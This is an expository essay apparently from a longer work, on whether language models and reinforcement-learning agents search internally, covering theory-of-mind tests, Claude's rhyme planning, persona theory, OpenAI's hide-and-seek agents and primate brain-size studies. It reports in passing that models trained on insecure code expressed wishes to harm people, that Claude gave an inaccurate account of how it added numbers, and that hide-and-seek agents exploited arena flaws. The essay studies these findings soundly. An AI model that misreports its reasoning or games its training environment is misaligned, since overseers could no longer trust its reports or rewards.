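A network could predict the seller's response without search. It could store a link between deadlines and quick sales without representing sellers at all. It could also represent the seller as hurried and produce what hurried people usually write. Or it could work out what the seller would gain by accepting, making a counter-offer or waiting for another buyer, and give most of the probability to the best option. Only this last method is internal search, and all three might predict ordinary sales equally well. Their predictions would differ in an unusual case, such as a seller who loses a £4,000 grant unless he completes the sale by noon. People face many unusual situations, so the savanna argument also applies here, with written situations in place of real ones.

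A good predictor has to do more than find the seller's best move, because sellers also lose their tempers, make arithmetic mistakes and accept bad offers out of politeness. It has to give each of these a suitable probability.

### Authors inside a language model

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a more general account of how prediction could lead a network to represent people. An author has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes. The training data contains only the writing. But most documents come from one author at one time, whose beliefs are fairly coherent, so inferring what kind of author wrote the beginning helps predict the rest. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate versions of the author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these influence the text the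 models generate.

Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling the articles by author. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state early in an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

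Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real text in 2017. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and a single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The unit's value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing it at an extreme value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

In both experiments, changing the representation changed the text, so the representation helped determine what the model wrote. But a model doesn't compare options when it recognises a pleased customer and writes what pleased customers write. Andreas also describes incoherent text from models of 2022. Given a sentence saying that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, one model added that she always made it for the narrator as a child.

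Some AI safety writers go further and describe the trained network as a simulator. On this view, the network resembles the laws of physics, which apply equally to a cautious person and a reckless one. A character in the generated text may plan, but its goals belong to the character and disappear when the scene ends. The word "simulator" may suggest too much about the mechanism, since Davis, who defends the view, agrees that language models are predictors and probably do not work by stepping a simulation forward in time. A network might therefore predict a planner's decision without going through the planner's steps.

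### When predicting is harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors, such as 8,633 followed by 89 and 97. The person who made the list only had to choose pairs of primes and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. Predicting a particular typing error requires detailed knowledge of the writer, who made it without effort. An author may also spend days on a passage that the network has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers for each token.

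Yudkowsky concluded that next-token training keeps rewarding improvement after a network reaches human ability. He also wrote that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks trained on it thought as people do. Commenters mostly accepted the conclusion about improvement but disputed the comparison with being human. How hard a task is depends on how well it must be done, and most things that people do also reward more ability than people have. One reviewer noted that Yudkowsky defended a weaker claim in the comments, that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task.

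The argument has mixed implications for whether networks search internally. Some text does reward searching, since factoring a number by trying one prime after another is a search. But the fixed number of layers limits how much a network can compute for each token, similar to the limit on running time that Hubinger and colleagues expect to discourage mesa-optimizers. A network can't repeat an author's three days of deliberation in one pass, so it has to rely heavily on patterns worked out during training. If networks also predict by methods that people don't use, there is less reason to expect them to have human-like machinery for making decisions.

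In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add.

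### What written text leaves out

Written text doesn't respond to the network's predictions, and the network gains or loses nothing from the events the text describes. A network that predicts the van sale doesn't gain the van or lose the money. Successful and failed bluffs contribute equally to the loss if they were equally hard to predict. This creates pressure to understand negotiators but no direct pressure to negotiate well. It also removes one possible incentive for manipulation, because the network's guesses never become part of the text, so it can't steer the conversation to make later text easier to predict.

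As training proceeds, easy patterns contribute less to the loss and the remaining errors lie in harder passages, which creates a sort of curriculum. But writers don't respond to the network's progress by making their text harder to predict. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trace the human culture behind such text to interactions between people, so a language model learns from the products of an arms race it was not part of. They doubt that learning from others' behaviour is enough for compounding innovation, because that behaviour must already be in the data.

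Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, take a similar view from developmental psychology. They argue that language models are better understood as cultural technologies, like writing and printing before them, that help people pass on what others have discovered, than as intelligent agents. To test the difference, they asked children, adults and language models to solve problems without the usual tool. For example, the choices for drawing a circle without a compass might include a ruler, which is more closely associated with compasses but doesn't work, and a teapot, whose round base can be traced. Children as young as three reliably chose objects like the teapot, and the models of the time did so less often than people.

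This is evidence that models can rely on association instead of reasoning about consequences, which is the main worry about inferring search from fluent text. The models date from 2023, and later ones may do much better. But the argument about cultural technology doesn't depend on how well the models score, since a library that contained the teapot trick would also supply the answer.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) reply in *The Persona Selection Model* that prediction can require a method as well as stored text. A network that has to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 can't rely on having seen that problem before, so it needs a procedure for multiplying. It also needs the rules of chess to continue many different chess games accurately. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to inferring a system's nature from its training task. At the level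 where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sensory experience, and the task alone doesn't determine which algorithm either one uses.

Both replies show that a system trained to transmit culture could also reason, but they don't show that it searches, because a multiplication procedure is a fixed sequence of steps with no options to compare.

### Tests of theory of mind

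Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. The standard test for it checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. The tester then asks the child where Anna will look for her keys. The correct answer is the drawer, and a child who says "the shelf" has not yet separated what Anna believes from what is true.

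In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave eleven language models 40 false-belief tasks. Each task had eight versions, including controls in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to answer all eight correctly to pass. The older models passed none. A version of ChatGPT from March 2023 passed 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

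Tomer Ullman had already raised doubts about earlier results of Kosinski's in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who can't see inside believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. The model seemed to be following the usual form of the story. Kosinski's controls in the later study reduce this problem, though they can't remove it for every possible change. Well-known tests are also hard to reuse because the stories and discussions of them end up in training data.

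*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did worse at noticing when a speaker accidentally said something tactless. This seemed to be because it avoided committing to an answer, since in follow-up tests it could identify the likely explanation when the question allowed for uncertainty.

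If these abilities are real, they support Andreas's claim that language models represent beliefs. They provide little evidence about search. Anna's false belief determines where she will look, so a network that tracks who saw what can answer without comparing actions. A better test of search would give Anna several possible plans and ask which one she will choose. Even then, the network might answer correctly by drawing on a familiar story.

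### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

More direct evidence comes from a study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, in which the same researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One poem began with a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Patterns of internal activity that the researchers associate with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was considering possible rhymes in advance rather than choosing one only at the end of the line.

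The researchers tested this by altering these patterns. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit". They also inserted patterns for "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" inserted it wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" inserted it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit.

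Next-token training can produce this kind of planning even though each loss concerns only one token. Human poets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, and the words in the middle depend on that choice, so a network that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. Training also rewards preparation directly. In a language model, computation at later positions can use information stored at earlier ones, so the gradient from the loss on a rhyme word also adjusts the computation at the preceding line break.

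The finding shows planning in a limited sense, because the model's choice of a later word controls the words before it. The model works backwards from its target, as one half of the Sokoban network's search does. It also represents at least two candidate words, which is closer to comparing options than anything in the theory-of-mind tests. But the candidates could come from simple associations with the sound and the subject, and the researchers did not show that the model tries out whole lines and picks the better one. Anthropic also acknowledges that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

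*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude result as qualitative, proposes much simpler ways to measure implicit planning, and applies them to rhymes and question answering. Simpler tests make it easier to check many models, including small ones. Question answering is a useful addition because the model can't use a rhyme scheme to predict where the important word will fall.

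Anthropic's researchers also found cases in which Claude seemed to start from the answer to a mathematical problem and construct steps that led to it. A commenter on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* suggested that this false reasoning is a special case of planning ahead, in which Claude works toward the answer as it would toward a rhyme.

### When answers start to have consequences

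Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after learning next-token prediction, and that later training could also have produced its planning. Developers call the prediction stage pre-training and the later stage post-training. At first, post-training mostly meant adjusting the model towards answers that people preferred. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

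Post-training changes several of the conditions that made text a weak form of social pressure. The model generates the output itself, and its reward depends on that output. If it runs a program that fails, it receives the error message as input and can try something else. This pressure is ecological because the program reacts as an object does. If the task includes a simulated customer or a rival seller, the pressure is social, and a bluff that fails earns a lower reward than one that works. In self-play, the rival also improves.

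Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Their account explains why AI assistants sometimes behave like people in ways that no developer intended. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie and would deliver products in person.

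Their account also explains some strange results of further training. When researchers trained models to write insecure code without being asked for it, the models also began, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to code is more likely to be malicious than someone who adds them on request, who may just be following instructions. The model's inference resembles the one about the van seller, except that it changes the model's own later behaviour.

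If the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour, the model's goals come from human examples, and post-training mostly chooses among them. It would also be easier for gradient descent to reuse a character that can already pursue goals than to build new machinery for pursuing them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far this holds. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers in post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study, small pre-trained models seemed to acquire new abilities when researchers trained them on difficult chess puzzles.

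They also describe a result that is hard to attribute to the Assistant's own voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who planned to flip a coin, then ask an easy probability question if it landed heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the pre-trained model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. Post-training had apparently biased the model's predictions about the world towards the outcome the Assistant would prefer.

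Search could also develop outside any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that moves between personas until it finds one that the user responds to. No single persona would need engagement as a goal, but the whole system would be searching for it. This system fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer better than a character who plans does, because the objective belongs to the network and persists when the character changes. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and closely tied to its training conditions. They also expect that scaling up post-training will create more opportunities for goals that don't come from a persona, although they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

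## Hide-and-seek: a case that mixes both pressures

Post-training can give a language model both objects to work on and rivals to outwit in the same run, but this mixture is better studied in much simpler agents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable objects. The generated arenas correspond to a changing habitat, and each team faces rivals that keep improving.

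### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. According to *SRL* (2023), a later paper on large-scale training, a generator lays out new walls for each game and supplies two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, drag nearby objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents receive positions and speeds as numbers instead of images, and only for things in front of them and in their line of sight. Each agent has its own memory.

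A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders score +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Hiders who stay out of sight to the end score 144. If the seekers find one halfway through the scoring steps and keep it in view, both teams finish on zero. Agents lose points for straying too far outside the play area, but they earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

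The agents learned through self-play with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One network of 1.6 million parameters controlled every agent on both teams, with each agent acting on its own observations. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent separate parameters, training still produced all the stages of strategy described below, but it took more games.

### Six stages of strategy

The timings in this table come from the paper and, for the last two stages, from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

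| Stage | New strategy | Why it paid | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Staying in or out of view is the only source of reward | From early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | Seekers can't see in or unlock the boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and climb in | The boxes are too high to climb without one | About 100 million |
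| 4 | Hiders move the ramps out of reach and lock them | Seekers can't bring a locked ramp to the fort | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, get onto a box and ride it to the fort | The ride gives them height and movement together | Nearly 390 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before the seekers can move | Seekers have nothing left to ride | About 458 million |

At each stage, a skill that had been of little use became valuable. Ramps didn't help seekers much while they could simply run after the hiders, but once the hiders were behind locked boxes, using a ramp could turn a heavy defeat into a win.

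The hiders needed only about 10 million more games to respond to the ramps, probably because they could already drag and lock boxes. The seekers took roughly 280 million games to develop their next strategy, which the researchers call box surfing. A seeker has to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and grab it while standing on it. The simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are off the ground, so the box then slides with the seeker. The seeker gets no reward for most of these steps until it completes the last one, which makes the skill hard to reach through small improvements. Baker and his team had expected ramp defence to be the final stage.

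The timings are approximate. In the paper's main account, ramp defence emerged after about 110 million games, but the default model took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach it in 34 hours of training.

The sequence also depended on the developers closing off easier ways to win. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, early versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. This won every time, so they had no need for a fort. The researchers enclosed the arena and penalised agents for leaving it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the outer wall and out of the game. Box surfing is also a quirk of the simulator, but it stayed in the game and led to the last two stages.

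### Which pressure did the work?

The paper's closest equivalent to a run without opponents used count-based exploration, a method that counts the states agents have visited and rewards them more for reaching rare ones. In the simplest version, a state included only the positions of boxes on the floor, so moving a box somewhere new earned reward. In the fullest version, it included everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe.

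OpenAI's own account of the work, *Emergent tool use*, reports that the exploring agents moved objects around with no apparent direction. Their use of the objects became less meaningful as the count covered more detail. This makes sense because almost every moment is new when described in detail, so an agent can earn novelty rewards without doing anything useful.

This comparison removes the opponents but also replaces the reward, so it doesn't show what agents would learn from playing hide-and-seek against opponents that never improved. Hiders trained against a fixed team of seekers that only chase might well still learn to build forts, because forts stop chasers. But they would have no reason to lock the ramps away, because those seekers would never use them. Learning opponents therefore seem most important in the later stages, where each strategy responds to one the other side learned.

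Removing the random walls tests the ecological pressure more directly. Without them, agents went through only two to four of the six stages. Less varied environments sometimes also led to cruder strategies, such as hiders running away while holding a box as a shield. All six stages still appeared with one hider and one seeker in every game, so the sequence didn't require teammates, although larger teams learned to coordinate. The social pressure that produced the sequence was rivalry.

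Variety could help by preventing the agents from memorising a single fort for a single room, which is close to the budget model's argument. It could also make discoveries more likely. *AutoDIME* (2022), which trained agents on a smaller version of the game, points out that they first discover a tool by accidentally moving an object in a useful way, and that such accidents are rarer in a larger arena. Among many random layouts, some will have a box so close to a doorway that one push completes a fort. The test without random walls doesn't separate these two effects, and only the prevention of memorising gives a reason to expect search.

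In Baker and colleagues' experiments, giving each agent its own locks instead of team locks, or changing the minimum number of long boxes, could greatly increase the number of training games agents needed. Agents also learned to use tools in other versions of the game, including some with food.

Neither pressure was enough without large-scale training. The default run updated the network on batches of 64,000 ten-step segments of play. Halving the batch barely changed the number of games needed to reach ramp defence, although larger batches took much less time to get there. Runs with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 never reached it within the games allowed. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of which changes help, so training may lose the signal from a rare success with a ramp. A stalled run is therefore weak evidence that its environment lacks the right pressure.

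The two pressures are also hard to separate within a single game. A seeker outside a fort has to solve a physical problem about boxes and ramps, but the problem exists only because the hiders built the fort. Biologists use the term niche construction for the way living things alter the environment that they and others then have to adapt to. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe it as a way for group dynamics to feed back into the complexity of the environment.

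### Did the skills transfer?

The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new single-agent tasks. For comparison, they trained two other groups on the same tasks, one that had first trained on count-based exploration and one that started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch objects disappear to the left or right and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration agents |
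| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order that it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Move boxes to marked positions | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

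The last result is the most surprising, since the hiders had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI suggests that the agents learned their skills in a tangled form that is hard to adapt with further training. The paper conjectures that the gains came from reusing the network's learned representation of the scene, while the other tasks would have required reusing whole skills.

This is only weak evidence against a general ability to plan constructions. A hider that planned its forts to stay out of sight would have no reason to build a wall around a cylinder, and further training would have to change its objective before its planning became useful. An agent with a fixed routine for building forts could do just as badly. The test measures how quickly a skill adapts to a new reward, which doesn't show whether the network compares options.

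### Foresight or habit

In their final strategy, the hiders lock every box before any seeker has tried to ride one. By then the network had played hundreds of millions of games, many of them against seekers that rode boxes, and training strengthened early locking because it led to higher scores. From outside, a habit learned this way would look the same as a plan based on what the seekers might do.

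The conditions give some reason to look for a plan. Hiders get no reward during the preparation phase, so anything they build then can be rewarded only later, and the network has memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search. But a learned habit can also link an early action to a late reward. Distinguishing a plan from a habit would require interventions like those on the Sokoban network, applied to any representation of the intended fort.

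Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to imitate how evolution fits agents to a niche or how people and other animals solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The published results fit the first description better. Each new strategy took between 10 million and 280 million games to appear, so the agents developed it over the course of training. A useful test would be to put an object the seekers had never encountered, such as a plank, into the arena and see whether they used it in the first game.

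Baker told Quanta Magazine that "we aren't doing evolution in this environment", though he saw some patterns similar to evolution's. His co-author Igor Mordatch said that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear whether the agents organised their knowledge as humans do.

### Later versions of the experiment

Several groups have reproduced the early stages. *SRL* reports the first four stages in the full game, up to hiders locking the ramps. Others used a smaller game called the quadrant scenario, with a single room in one corner of a square arena. *AutoDIME* added a "teacher", a second learner rewarded for choosing useful starting conditions for each game. One version went through all four stages, though the published progression comes from a single training run.

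*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reached the same four stages with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Its method often starts games from situations that agents have already reached and can still learn a lot from, and it needed about half as many samples as ordinary self-play. The paper also tested ramp use separately, comparing its method with one that starts from easy cases chosen by people. The results suggest that a well-chosen series of starting positions may partly replace an improving opponent as a way to lead an agent to a difficult skill.

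Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let their agents fly. They report that the agents first ran and chased, then built forts, and that small changes to the reward or the training settings can greatly change the result. None of these later accounts describes box surfing, which appeared in the original experiment only after nearly 300 million more games.

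*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited the game with agents based on a pretrained model. One hider arranges the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees only generated video from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each role reviews its own play and adds lessons to a written "playbook" for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50 games.

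The report compares these figures with the 25 million and 100 million games of 2019 but warns against treating them as a direct measure of efficiency. The OpenAI agents started with random parameters, whereas the pretrained model already had general knowledge of objects and tools and had to learn how to apply it in this arena. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. This is closer to Toussaint's on-the-spot problem solving than anything in the 2019 results. But the rival's role is also less clear, because a model that already knows what ramps are for may not need an arms race to discover their use.

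## What comparisons across species show about diet, group living and brain size

Biologists compare living species to see which ways of life go with large brains. They can't rerun primate evolution without fruit or group living, whereas OpenAI's researchers could remove the random walls from hide-and-seek and retrain the agents. Biologists have reached conflicting answers, often from much the same data.

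### Why related species are not independent data points

Most of these comparisons fit an equation such as

log(brain) = a + b₁ log(body) + b₂ (fruit in diet) + b₃ log(group size) + error

Each species is one row of data. Each b estimates how brain size changes with one variable when the others stay the same, and the error is the variation in brain size that the equation doesn't explain. Ordinary regression assumes that the errors of different species are unrelated. But if ten living species descend from a monkey that had a large brain and ate fruit, all ten may have inherited both traits. Ordinary regression would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence for a link between eating fruit and having a large brain, although the combination may have arisen only once.

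Phylogenetic regression (PGLS) uses the family tree to correct for this. The usual version assumes that errors drift at random along the branches, a pattern called Brownian motion, so the correlation between two species' errors is proportional to the history they share. The primate tree that Grabowski and colleagues used goes back 73 million years. Two species that separated 5 million years ago share 68 million years of it, so their errors should have a correlation of 68/73, or about 0.93. Two measurements with that correlation give only as much information about an average as 2/(1 + 0.93), or about 1.04, independent ones.

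PGLS gives more weight to differences between close relatives, because they are expected to be alike. For example, one species may have switched to eating leaves and have a much smaller brain than its close relative. Milton's comparison of howlers and spider monkeys was a single contrast of this kind, and PGLS in effect combines many.

Researchers usually also estimate a number, λ, that scales these correlations from 0 (the family tree makes no difference) to 1 (full Brownian motion). Dunbar and Shultz consider the correction unnecessary for primates, because related primates often differ in group size and other behaviour. But the correction is for the regression's errors, which can be similar in related species even when group size is not. Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, estimated λ close to 1 in their regressions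 of brain size, which is good evidence that the correction is needed there.

### How little variation body size leaves

Larger bodies need larger brains to run them, and this accounts for most of the variation in brain size between primates. Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, estimated that brain size rises with body weight to the power 0.667 in their 40 species, so a doubling of weight goes with a brain about 59% larger. Body weight alone accounted for 94% of the variation, compared with around 80% for Grabowski and colleagues, and 77% and 73% in the two datasets that Powell and colleagues analysed. The samples and calculations differ, but in every case body weight leaves only a small part of the variation for diet, group living and everything else.

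Grabowski and colleagues think that explaining half of a remaining 20% of variation would still be a substantial result. Powell and colleagues explained far less than half of what remained. Adding five variables describing how the animals live raised the share of variation explained from 77% to 80% in one dataset and from 73% to 75% in the other.

The variation in brain size that body size does not explain can still include large differences, because primate brains vary almost a thousandfold in size. Spider monkeys and howlers have bodies of about the same size, so body size explains none of the twofold difference between their brains.

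Researchers usually control for body weight by including it in the equation. Calculating relative brain size first and analysing it separately gives biased estimates when body weight is correlated with the other variables. But Dunbar and Shultz warn that when brain size is one of the predictors, including body weight can reverse the sign of an estimated effect, because the two are closely correlated.

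### From group size to diet

Dunbar's 1992 study compared 38 genera, or groups of closely related species, using measurements of brain parts that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981. It did not correct for how the genera are related. Dunbar fitted a line that predicts group size from the neocortex, then extended it to the human brain. The predicted human group size, about 150 people, became known as "Dunbar's number".

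Grabowski and colleagues list 17 comparative studies published between 1980 and 2019, each covering between 19 and 186 species. Some linked larger brains to group size, others to diet, home range or mating system, and several to a mixture of these. Many used Stephan's brain measurements.

In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham analysed a larger sample of 144 species with PGLS, which corrects for shared ancestry. They reported that diet predicted brain size, but group size did not once they had accounted for body weight and diet. Fruit-eaters had larger brains, which the researchers attributed partly to the mental demands of foraging. The result looked decisive for the ecological side because of the large sample and the correction for ancestry.

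Later that year, Powell and colleagues tested whether such results depend on who compiled the data. They ran the same analysis on two compilations of primate behaviour, each covering roughly 100 species. The variables were home range, group size, diet, whether the species is active by day or night, and whether it lives on the ground or in trees.

| Species analysed | Result with the first compilation | Result with the second compilation |
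|---|---|---|
| All species available | Home range and daytime activity go with larger brains | Only home range does |
| The same species in both | Only diet is significant | Only home range is significant |
| Different species in each | Leaf-eating goes with smaller brains | No variable is significant |

The middle row is the most troubling because only the behavioural records differed, while the species, brain measurements, family tree and method were identical. Repeating the analysis over 1,000 possible family trees gave the same pattern for the full datasets, so uncertainty about the tree did not cause the disagreement.

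One likely cause is that a single average describes a species poorly. In one population of yellow baboons, groups ranged from 8 to 44 animals. Across baboon populations, estimates vary about 20-fold for group size and about 100-fold for home range. Diet and home range are also hard to separate, since fruit-eaters usually range widely to find food that grows in scattered patches.

Across the full datasets, home range appeared in all seven of the best-fitting models and group size in only two. When Powell and colleagues restricted the analysis to the species Stephan had measured, the best model in both compilations included group size and leaf-eating. Much of the early support for the social brain hypothesis may therefore have depended on which species Stephan happened to measure. Powell and colleagues still did not conclude that home range was the true cause of large brains, because they could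 not cleanly separate it from diet and activity period.

### Sixty-three models from 40 species

Wartel and colleagues varied the equation by fitting every combination of one or more of six commonly used predictors to the 40 species with complete data. This gave 63 models for the whole brain and 63 for the neocortex, all of which included body weight. Each predictor appeared in 32 of the 63 models for each outcome.

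They then counted how often each predictor was statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when the predictor has no real relationship with brain size (p < 0.05).

| Predictor | Whole brain: significant models out of 32 | Neocortex: significant models out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
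| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Number of males in the group | 2 | 0 |
| Life span | 26 | 6 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 | 11 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

The counts for males are uncertain because the smallest p-values the paper gives for them don't match, but the contrast between the results for fruit and for females is clear. A researcher who measured whole brains would probably conclude that diet mattered, and one who measured the neocortex in the same 40 species would conclude that group size did.

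Counting how many models reach significance exaggerates some of the instability. The p-value for fruit in the whole-brain models ranged from 0.007 to 0.061, so the six non-significant models only just missed the threshold. The p-value for female group size ranged from 0.017 to 0.540, so its apparent importance did depend on the other variables in the model.

This happens partly because the predictors overlap. If fruit-eating species also tend to live longer and in larger groups, the regression can't easily separate the effects of these variables, and adding or removing one changes the estimates for the rest. Wartel and colleagues suspected such overlap, although the usual diagnostic showed no serious problem and their more detailed check ran poorly.

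Researchers often compare competing equations with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. For the whole brain, the model chosen this way included every predictor except innovation. In that model, doubling the number of females was associated with a brain about 8% larger. However, the criterion can only rank the equations researchers choose to compare, and a model that predicts well need not identify causes.

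The study's strongest evidence for the social brain hypothesis is that female group size was significant in every neocortex model. Wartel and colleagues were cautious about this result because researchers have tested many variables against the same brain measurements. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of irrelevant variables would produce one significant result on average. But a significant result is less likely to be due to chance when an earlier theory predicted it, as Dunbar's did here.

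Wartel and colleagues re-ran earlier studies with different data. When they pooled the dietary and social data from DeCasien's analysis with other sources, fruit was no longer a significant predictor of brain size. When they instead kept those data and changed the brain measurements, group size was significant and fruit was not. They wrote that "we could have presented support for any hypothesis of our choice".

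A re-estimate of Dunbar's number, with more data and a correction for the species' family tree, was 22 people instead of 150. The 95% prediction interval ran from 0.000001 to 309,856,548. It is so wide because the model works in logarithms, and an uncertainty of about seven units on either side becomes a factor of ten million when converted back to people. The data can't predict human group size in this way, so the new figure is no better an estimate than the old one.

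### A model in which adaptation takes time

Grabowski and colleagues criticised the standard form of PGLS for assuming that a species' brain adjusts immediately to its present diet and social life. The method treats a monkey species whose ancestors began eating leaves a million years ago the same as one whose ancestors did so 20 million years ago, even if the first has barely begun to adapt.

Their model gives each way of life an optimal brain size and lets species move towards it gradually:

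dy = −α(y − θ) dt + b dx + σ dB

Here y is the logarithm of brain size, θ is the optimum for the species' diet and social life, and x is the logarithm of body weight. The number α sets how fast the brain approaches the optimum, and the last term adds random change. The half-life, ln 2/α, is the time a species takes to cover half the distance to the optimum. With a half-life of 10 million years, a lineage that changed its diet 20 million years ago would have moved three quarters of the way to its new optimum.

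The dataset contained brain and body measurements for 183 species, 128 of which also had complete behavioural data. The best model included diet, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body weight did not. These results gave some support to both sides of the old dispute over diet and group living, though in a form that neither had emphasised.

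Brains became smaller in lineages that took to eating leaves. The model predicts that leaf-eating would reduce brain size by almost 50% over 73 million years in one mating system and by 36% in another. These estimates are imprecise, and the second is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence for an effect of diet is mainly that the best-fitting model includes it. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that leaf-eaters need a large digestive system, which uses energy that could have gone to the brain. If so, the link between leaf-eating and smaller brains reflects the energy available for the brain and is little evidence about the difficulty of finding food. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, finding fruit may have first made large brains useful, and leaf-eaters later lost the need for them.

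Among social factors, mating system mattered more than group size. One of the largest increases in brain size came with a change from males whose ranges overlap those of several scattered females to groups in which several males and several females mate. Over the whole tree, this change would make brains about three times as large. But it occurred on a single early branch, just after the ancestors of monkeys and apes separated from tarsiers, so other changes in that lineage may explain part of the increase.

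Doubling group size, by contrast, reduced predicted brain size by 2.7%. Grabowski and colleagues attribute this small negative effect to lemurs and their relatives. They don't consider it strong evidence against the social brain hypothesis, because it appears only after the model accounts for mating system.

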